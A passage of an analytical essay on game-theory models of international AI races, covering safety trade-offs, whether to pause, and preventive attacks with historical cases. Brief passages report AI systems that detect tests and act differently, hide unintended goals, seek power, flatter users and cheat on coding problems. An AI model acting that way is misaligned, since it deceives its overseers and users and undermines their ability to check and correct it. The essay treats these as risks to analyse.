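The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The paper reaches the same result. Δ/*e* is an upper limit because a rival that abandoned all its precautions could force the leader down to a safety level of about Δ.

A lead of 0.1 means that the rival could catch up by giving up a tenth of the precautions needed for complete safety. With that lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, it chooses safety of 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

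### When the leader misjudges its lead

Now suppose the true lead is 0.1 but the leader thinks it is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the rival can win with a level just under 0.7. The rival will do so, because winning is worth almost 0.7 to it and losing only 0.4. The leader loses the race because of its mistake, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 30%.

The mistake even leaves the leader better off on average. An informed leader wins the race, but its AI is so dangerous that its expected payoff is only 0.2. A mistaken leader loses to a rival with a much safer AI and has an expected payoff of 0.35. But if the leader's enmity were 1, it would get nothing from the rival's success.

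This happy result depends on the rival knowing about the mistake. In the informed case, the rival cuts its own safety to 0.1, which stops the leader from being more careful. If the rival wrongly assumes that the leader knows the true gap, it will still choose 0.1 and will win with an AI that has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The table applies the same reasoning to other mistakes, with a true lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5:

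| Lead the leader thinks it has | Safety it chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster if the rival knows what the leader believes | Chance of disaster if the rival thinks the leader is well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | Leader | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.2 | Leader | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Rival | 70% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Rival | 30% | 90% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | Rival | 10% | 90% |

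A leader that overestimates its rival takes extra risks when it would have won anyway. Underestimating the rival can make the race safer, but in the bargaining model it makes war more likely. A government that thinks its rival is weak may take more time to develop AI safely but demand more in negotiations. It may also discover its mistake halfway through the race and suddenly drop its precautions. The race model leaves out this possibility because each team chooses only once.

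### Does it help to know the rival's strength?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes the race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and compare three situations. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
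|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance looks safest only when teams don't know their own capability either. According to the paper, this was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was, but it poorly describes companies that now test their own models constantly. Governments can still change how much they know about each other, and more of that knowledge makes the race more dangerous in the first row of the table and safer in the second.

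*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same payoffs but adds luck. Each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the better performer doesn't always win. A state that is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and nearly 100% if *m* is 100.

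Luck makes caution less of a disadvantage, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. The payoffs imply that two states that know they are evenly matched will choose safety of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, they choose complete safety if *m* is 4 or less, but only 0.4 if *m* is 10 and 0.04 if *m* is 100. In the original model, which has no luck, they would choose no safety.

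Learning about a rival has two opposite effects. States compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so openness usually makes the race safer. They also find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

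Their historical example is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The project went ahead partly because the Americans didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail.

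Whether openness would help in an AI race therefore depends on how decisive the race is. According to the paper, a race is likely to be highly decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, and less so when researchers must search widely for something that works. Much recent progress in AI has come from applying more computing power to known methods, which suggests a fairly decisive race. If superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has had yet, luck will matter more and openness should be safer.

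A country that is far behind may also behave differently from the rival in these models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In its model, the state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap in the same model lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A government that tries to make the race safer by pulling further ahead of a bitter enemy could therefore make it more dangerous.

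### When a country would choose to hold back

Other models address whether a country should race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects the risks. One country is certain to reach AGI first, and it gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c*, the expected harm from a more dangerous AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.

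A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off at the normal pace. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game. Each holds back if it expects the other to, but accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate, because the danger then exists anyway.

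Suppose coming first is worth 100 points, coming second is worth 40, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then gains a country 12 points before counting the added danger. If that danger takes 10 points from each country, both accelerate and get 60 each instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. If it takes 15, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 12/15, or 80%. A government that is 70% sure of its rival's restraint would therefore accelerate, even if both countries would prefer that neither did.

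Abraham and colleagues also model a race that can last many rounds, with a chance *p* in each that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, both countries profit from ordinary AI progress. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where accelerating gains 12 and costs 10, two countries that choose their pace for the whole race can hold back if doing so earns each of them at least 2(1 − *p*)/*p* more per round than accelerating alone would. This margin is about 0.2 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 18 if the chance is 90%. A false report that AGI is about to arrive could therefore lead countries to accelerate when they would otherwise have kept holding back. But the paper doesn't model such misjudgements, because it assumes that both countries have the same information and see the risks alike.

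*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a country might pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In the paper's model, a country that wins after pausing to make its AI safe causes no catastrophe, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing one, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*, which can be greater than 1. The variable σ measures how uncertain the countries are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a higher σ makes the result depend more on luck.

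The paper's formulas imply that evenly matched countries in a winner-take-all contest with σ = 0.1 will both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does. If σ is 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so countries that are less sure how to win have more reason to pause.

Under the same formulas, a mistake about the rival can determine whether both countries pause or race. Suppose the catastrophe cost is 2 and the two countries are actually even. If one wrongly thinks it leads by 0.2, it will pause whatever its rival does, because it expects to win anyway. The rival will also pause if it knows this. But if the first country wrongly thinks it is 0.2 behind, it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival will race too. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap makes a pause more likely,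 but they have not modelled it. This example suggests that the effect depends on whether countries overestimate or underestimate their rivals.

A country that underestimates its rival still takes a risk. If the catastrophe cost is only 1.4, the country that wrongly believes it is ahead still pauses, but its rival races and has an 82% chance of winning.

The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. But this is weak evidence about the people who would decide. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

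In the basic model of *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated rounds can help, because a country that breaks an arrangement loses years of shared gains.

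All three papers find that countries have more reason to hold back when the shared danger is large. But that danger can restrain only governments that believe in it. If one government fears losing control of AI and the other thinks the fear is science fiction, the first may pause development alone, and the second may see the pause as a chance to get ahead.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

In a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a fast, open race, citing the early nuclear age. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous and argues that a fast race would shorten it, whereas a slow one could produce many secret "almost-AGIs" that fail in unpredictable ways.

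Kreps favors partial openness. She assumes that countries can see one another's test results and how much computing power they use, while the details of the models stay private. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive. She hopes countries will take small, verifiable steps, since even enemies want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

Brundage argues in the same collection that fast competition makes developers careless. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2023, companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much, and AI coding tools sometimes cheated on problems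 instead of solving them. Brundage accepts that companies had also become quicker at testing, but he argues that if this fully explained the shorter testing periods, they should have fixed more of the known faults before release.

He fears that as armed forces hand more decisions to AI, they will cut corners in the same way. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do great damage before anyone can stop them. The term comes from the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

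Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues support her on openness, at least if the race is not too decisive. But the model by Abraham and colleagues suggests that restraint gets harder when governments expect AGI soon. Faster progress also makes intelligence reports go out of date sooner, which would add to the confusion she wants to reduce. The collection's editors also warn that competition may itself make companies and countries less willing to be open. OpenAI's use of a stronger internal model than the one it sells supports that concern.

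She also assumed a slower timetable, on which speeding up AGI could have spared the world decades of uncertainty. AI systems already do frontier work in mathematics and physics, so there may be little of that period left to shorten, and Brundage's worry about skipped tests is more urgent. Governments could adopt her proposals for published tests and shared information about computing power without trying to speed up AGI development.

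### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would lead to three dangers.

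The first danger is war. If superintelligence would let the United States overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the Americans could hide their progress, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning the race. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. Katzke and Futerman think the necessary data centres and supply chains are too large to hide. And if China had a good chance of winning, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

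They also expect a race to make losing control of superintelligence more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or interfere, so only very rapid progress is likely to bring a decisive advantage. But rapid progress leaves little time to learn how to control a system, and a system strong enough to defeat a great power's army could also defeat its owner's army.

Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. The public would have had little say in a project built quickly and in secret.

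Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game described above. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These payoffs follow their text; their table swaps the 2 and the 0. With the payoffs in the text, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

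That threshold is much lower than the 80% in the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, entirely because the payoffs differ. Katzke and Futerman chose numbers that make racing alone almost worthless. A government that expected to survive any attack while building its superintelligence, and to keep control of it, might value racing alone at 15. It would then prefer to race even if it were sure its rival would hold back.

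In the paper's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, but it would stop if it put the chance of China building superintelligence at 5%. The decision depends on an estimate of China's plans that intelligence agencies would find very hard to make.

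The argument about war is also incomplete, because China would react to what it believed about the American project, and satellites can show it a data centre but not how capable the models inside are. The Americans might therefore build up a large lead while China still thought the race was close. This would reduce the danger of an attack for a time and leave more room for safety work, but a single spy or a boastful company could end that by revealing the lead.

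Katzke and Futerman show that it is inconsistent to promise a decisive advantage while assuming that rivals will do nothing as someone else gains it. Their argument has less force against people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI for economic reasons. They accept this, and say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Three risks at once

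Rendall and colleagues give a different list of three risks. A country that races for superintelligence might lose to its rival, start a war, or lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman worry about what would happen to democracy if the United States won, while Rendall and colleagues put more weight on the possibility that it would not win.

Measures against one of these risks can increase another, so no single estimate of a rival, high or low, is safe for every purpose. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that cuts its precautions is less likely to lose the race but more likely to cause a disaster. A leader that moves slowly because it thinks its rival is weak may reduce the risk of disaster while raising the risk of losing. The same low opinion of its rival could also lead it into a war.

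Rendall and colleagues accept that a race might lead to war even without an attack on an AI project. Governments under pressure might automate more of their nuclear decisions, and a weaker country that feared for its deterrent might be especially tempted. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a race would also raise the stakes in the already dangerous dispute over the island.

In discussing the risk of losing control of AI, Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons remain largely unknown. Several different goals could produce the same good behaviour in tests. Many current systems can also detect tests, and some behave differently as a result. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues argue that, although disaster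 is not certain, a government would be foolish to ignore a danger this large just because it seemed unlikely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the same danger as a reason to race, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can spend part of it on safety. The formula Δ/*e* partly supports this, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the leader must also want to be careful, and the rival must let it get that far ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt both, and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

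Some observers think much of the talk of a race comes from the United States, especially from technology companies that profit from it. China has not adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. If these observers are right, the greater danger is that American preparations convince China to start a race. But their evidence is mostly China's public behavior, and a secret military project could look the same from outside. In a coordination game, Washington need not be certain that China is holding back, but it needs more confidence than public statements can provide.

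Their main proposal, which needs less trust, is that countries share AI safety research, even with rivals, because no state gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Suppose that, in the race model, shared research halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. The leader's maximum safety level then doubles, from Δ/*e* to 2Δ/*e*. With a lead (Δ) of 0.1 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader could choose safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. The gain would be smaller if the rival used the same research to build more capable AI and narrow the gap, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share.

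## Attacking first to stop a rival or to keep a lead

Two governments can agree on their relative strength and still go to war if one expects to be weaker later. The rising state could offer generous terms to avoid a fight, but nothing would oblige it to honour them once it was stronger. Fearon's 1995 article calls this inability to make a credible promise a commitment problem. The political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war because the rising state can't concede enough now to make up for what its rival stands to lose later.

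AGI could give two kinds of state a reason to attack first. A state that has fallen behind may want to attack before its rival reaches AGI, and a state that alone has AGI may want to attack before its rival catches up. The state with AGI is much stronger, but it too has reason to expect its position to get worse.

### Why generous terms may not prevent a war

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them in each of two periods. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps everything in both. One state is declining, with a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.4 chance in the second, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1.

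If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival only has to offer what the declining state could then get by fighting, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The most it can count on from peace is therefore 1.3, so it attacks.

In principle, a peace deal could leave both states better off than war. If war also costs the rising state 0.1, it expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from being attacked. It would therefore prefer to hand over the whole prize now and 0.55 of it later, keeping 0.45 for itself. The declining state would get 1.55, which is also more than it expects from war. But in the second period, the rising state could cut its offer to 0.3, and the declining state would be too weak to refuse. The declining state foresees this and attacks at the start, although neither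 side has misjudged anything.

In this example, the declining state does better to wait if the cost of war is above 0.6. At a cost of 0.7, fighting now is worth only 0.9, while waiting is worth 1, even though the state will later be too weak to threaten war and may get nothing. Below 0.4, raising the cost doesn't weaken the incentive to attack, because it lowers the value of fighting now and of fighting later by the same amount.

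The size of the shift also matters. If war has a cost of 0.1 and the declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning today, it attacks only if it expects that chance to fall below 0.6. It accepts a smaller decline because what it receives today makes up for the loss.

### When a low opinion of the rival leads to an attack

The declining state has to estimate how strong its rival is today and how strong it will become. Underestimating the rival's present strength makes an attack look more attractive, while underestimating its future strength makes waiting look safer. In the table, the declining state's true chance of winning is 0.6 now and 0.4 later, and fighting a war lowers its payoff by 0.1.

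| What the declining state believes | Chance now | Chance later | Value of attacking | Best peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Wait |
| The rival is weaker today than it really is | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Attack |
| The rival is weaker today and will stay weaker | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.55 | Attack |
| The rival will make no progress | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | Wait |
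| The rival will progress faster than it really will | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Attack |

A state that attacks because it wrongly puts its chance of winning at 0.8 gives up a peace worth 1.3 for a war that is really worth 1.1. Its estimate of the rival's present strength counts double in this example, because winning today brings the prizes of both periods. Underestimating a rival both now and in the future therefore makes an attack more likely, even though it also makes the future look less frightening.

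The most dangerous belief is that the rival is weak now but will soon be strong. Leaders could easily believe this about a rival that is developing AI. A Chinese general might think that American bases near Taiwan are vulnerable today but will be untouchable once the United States has AGI. An American official might think China's army is weak but fear a secret breakthrough in a Chinese laboratory. Either could be wrong about the rival's current strength, its future strength or both.

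Underestimating a rival can also lead a state to underestimate the damage it would suffer in a war. If a state has a 0.8 chance of winning now and a 0.4 chance later, and its losses in a war would really equal 0.7 of the value of winning, it should wait. But if it believes that the rival cannot or will not hit back hard, it may put those losses at 0.1 and attack.

### Four things that make a preventive attack more likely

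Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, without trying to predict whether anyone will build AGI. Their framework has four variables, which the AI research newsletter Import AI quotes from a later version of the paper.

The framework starts with the expected shift in the balance of power. Leaders are most likely to attack if they think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first-mover advantage to last. A lasting advantage would frighten a state that was behind, because it might never recover, but would reassure the state with the monopoly, which could keep its lead without fighting. The monopolist has the most to gain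 from attacking when its advantage is large but about to disappear.

Leaders must also judge whether an attack would work. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but engineers can copy a model's weights to another site, and the researchers will still know how to train the next one. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. An attack on a rival's AI project might likewise delay it by only a few months and drive it into hiding. That delay could still be enough for an attacker that was itself close to AGI. Chip factories would take much longer to replace than software, so they may be more tempting targets. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would give an attacker less to gain.

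The third variable is what the attacker could lose, and for nuclear powers a small risk of escalation can outweigh everything else. Suppose that stopping a rival's AGI project would be worth 0.4 to the attacker, in the units of the earlier example, and that a strike has a 50% chance of succeeding. The strike is then worth 0.2 before counting the risk of escalation. If it also has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war in which the attacker would lose 50, the expected loss is 0.5, which is more than even a guaranteed success would bring. But a leader who thinks the rival would never dare to retaliate may put that risk at 0.1%. The expected loss is then only 0.05, and the strike looks worthwhile. No intelligence agency can tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, so the decision may depend on how willing the leader thinks the rival is to retaliate.

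Finally, Burdette and Demelash consider how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. A state that expects a war sooner or later will prefer to fight while its chances are good. If it expects the rival to use AGI mainly to cure diseases and sell software, it has little reason to fight. The United States did not consider attacking Britain to stop it from testing an atomic bomb in 1952, because it did not expect to fight Britain.

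These variables can offset one another. Leaders might fear AGI intensely and still hold back because they don't know where the rival keeps its best model. A cheap, deniable cyberattack might tempt leaders who are only mildly worried. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), based on the threat of such sabotage.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

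Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one.

The working paper and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, agree on both points, but the working paper compares the chances of preventive war, while the later version compares the chances of preventive attacks. The difference matters because a state can attack without starting a war, for example by disabling a training run with malware or bombing a single building. Both versions describe the probability of war as low, but that is compatible with a good deal of sabotage, as long as the victim tolerates it.

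Uncertainty helps explain this finding. A state losing the race ought to be more desperate than one that has just won, but before anyone has AGI, the losing state would have to go to war over a forecast. It may not know how close its rival is or what AGI will be able to do. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to argue that this uncertainty may either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The monopolist faces less uncertainty because it has seen what its own AGI can do and can use it to plan the attack.

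The state that is behind may also have a safer way to catch up. China could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the model, distil it or rediscover the method once it knew it existed. Suppose China thought it had a 0.8 chance of winning a war today and expected that chance to fall only to 0.7, because it could follow quickly. If the cost of war were 0.1, waiting would be worth 1.6 and fighting 1.5, so China would wait.

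However, China's ability to catch up quickly, which reassures China in this example, would alarm the United States. Suppose the Americans had AGI and a 0.8 chance of winning, but expected China to catch up within a year, reducing their chance to 0.5. At the same cost, fighting would be worth 1.5 and waiting 1.4. China's ability to catch up may therefore make war less likely before the first AGI appears and more likely afterwards. This is probably the best argument for Burdette and Demelash's finding, and it suggests that the dangerous period could be short. If China's best models are about half a year behind, an American president might have only months to decide whether to use force to keep the monopoly.

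The argument depends heavily on the cost of war. If that cost is 0.7, the American monopolist would get 0.9 from fighting and at least 1 from waiting. To lower the cost, AGI would have to protect American cities from Chinese nuclear weapons, which Fearon and others doubt it could do. The United States might also have to bomb China's laboratories every few years, because China would keep trying to build AGI once the Americans had shown it was possible.

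A state also might not know in time that its rival was about to get AGI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to advance from AGI to superintelligence. A sudden jump, perhaps from a better algorithm, could catch China unawares, though IAPS thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. A state that missed the jump would have no chance to attack beforehand, and might find out about its rival's monopoly only when the rival began to use it.

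### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. Early in 1946, General Groves wrote that a truly realistic country would not let any power it was not firmly allied with make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy such a power's capacity to make them. President Truman never adopted this policy.

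He had practical reasons as well as moral ones. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have advanced quickly into western Europe. In the model's terms, the American monopoly on atomic bombs did not bring a high chance of winning with small losses.

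Beliefs about the rival also reduced the pressure to attack. The CIA forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1953, so the American monopoly seemed likely to last for years and there was no obvious deadline for an attack. After the Soviet test proved this prediction wrong, more people argued openly for preventive war. In September 1950, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to. By then the government had considered and rejected preventive war in the strategy paper NSC 68.

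This case counts against the view that a monopolist will fight to keep its monopoly. But the Americans thought they had time, and their monopoly did not help them find the Soviet sites. An AGI monopolist might have less time and know much more about its rival.

### China's bomb programme, 1963–1964

President Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear bomb more than most of his advisers did. In July 1963, he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied several options, including air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

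A State Department study in April 1964 argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. It estimated that bombing would at best put them out of operation for four or five years. It also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify major political damage or military risks. On September 15, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on October 16.

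American intelligence was wrong in ways that would have undermined an attack. In late August, analysts had predicted that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which it was producing earlier than they had thought. Bombers sent to stop the test by destroying the plutonium reactor would have hit the wrong target. An attacker could make the same kind of mistake with AI by bombing a rival's largest data centre after the rival had trained its best model on rented computers abroad.

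Johnson's advisers thought China's bomb would matter less than Kennedy had feared, and they were largely right. They held back because they expected the bomb to do little for China, so a low estimate of a rival's prospects can sometimes keep the peace. That estimate would not have kept the peace if they had also thought an attack would be easy.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders attacked the United States even though they knew it was much richer. In the summer of 1941, the Americans froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports in response to Japan's expansion in China and Indochina. Japan had been buying about 80% of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most. Congress had also voted in 1940 to greatly expand the American navy. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941 but would be only about 30% as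 strong by 1944.

Japan's situation illustrates the commitment problem. It could have got some oil by withdrawing from China, but that would have left it even weaker against any later American demand, and the Americans could not have proved that they wouldn't make one. Japan's leaders preferred to fight while they still had fuel and a strong navy.

Japan's leaders misjudged American determination more than American industry. In the summer of 1941, a government institute in Tokyo had simulated the war and predicted defeat. The leaders went ahead partly because they hoped a few early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a compromise peace. The attack on Pearl Harbor had the opposite effect. A modern government could count its rival's chips and models accurately and still misjudge how the rival would respond to an attack.

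The case also shows why a state might refuse to let a rival lead and catch up later. Japan could not wait, because its oil reserves were running down under the embargo. A country that depends on foreign chips and expects to lose access to them has a similar reason to act early, though a chip shortage would not halt its armed forces as running out of oil would.

### Iran's nuclear programme, 2025 and 2026

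Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb, but American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building one. The attack was therefore preventive, meaning that it was aimed at what Iran might do later.

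Iran also looked unusually weak. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in raids in October 2024 and crippled Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. The Syrian government, another ally of Iran, fell that December. Leaders who feared a future Iranian bomb could thus see a chance to attack at little risk.

The bombing did great damage but did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. Eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly because of the programme.

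The second war lasted far longer than the first. The attackers used AI targeting but had not ended it by late November. If Washington expected a repeat of the short war of 2025, it underestimated its rival. When Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, it showed that a much weaker state can hit the computers that AI depends on.

Burdette and Demelash's framework fits these four cases reasonably well. The United States held back in the 1940s and in 1964, when an attack seemed likely to gain it little and might have led to a much larger war. It attacked Iran when it expected to suffer little harm in return. Japan attacked because its leaders thought decline was certain and conflict inevitable, and it suffered terrible losses. But four well-known cases can't show how often states in this position attack, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons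 at the time. An attack on American or Chinese AI would be riskier than an attack in any of these cases.

### Reasons to doubt that states would attack

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. A missile base is plainly a military threat, but most people would see a data centre as a place that answers questions and writes software. A president would have to explain to the public and to allies why destroying one was worth risking a nuclear war. It is also unclear whether a less risky cyberattack would stop a large AI programme.

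However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, when it thought the Soviet Union was about to gain an important advantage. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The crisis supports them only in part, because Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes on the missile sites that several of his advisers wanted, and he left Khrushchev time to back down.

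Leaders' disbelief in AGI also protects against preventive war, but it may not last. According to Import AI, government advisers who convince leaders that powerful AI will transform the world may give them a reason to attack, while advisers who say little may leave them unprepared when it arrives. Keeping governments ignorant seems worse, because an impressive demonstration by a rival could suddenly change their minds before they had made plans or set up ways to talk to each other.

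People outside government have already begun some planning for an attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, argues that Washington should prepare for the possibility that China will reach AGI first. He wants the government to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French news article, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He also wants intelligence agencies to decide in advance what evidence would justify such measures. That is sensible even for a government that never intends to attack, because officials who have agreed on a standard of proof are less likely to act on a rumour. But if Chinese officials learned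 of detailed plans to bomb their data centres, they might conclude that conflict was inevitable, which is one of the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely.

Burdette and three RAND colleagues, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak, place preventive war among six pathways by which AI could contribute to a major war. As RAND summarises their article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the pathways are:

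- **Shifts in the balance of power:** A state that gains a large advantage from AI may see new opportunities for aggression.
- **Preventive war:** A state that fears a rival's future advantage may attack before the rival has it.
- **Cheaper aggression:** Leaders may be readier to fight if AI reduces the number of soldiers and the amount of money they expect to lose.
- **Unrest at home:** If AI causes economic and social upheaval, leaders may try to direct public anger at a foreign enemy.
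- **Accidents:** A military AI system may do something its operators did not intend and so start or worsen a crisis.
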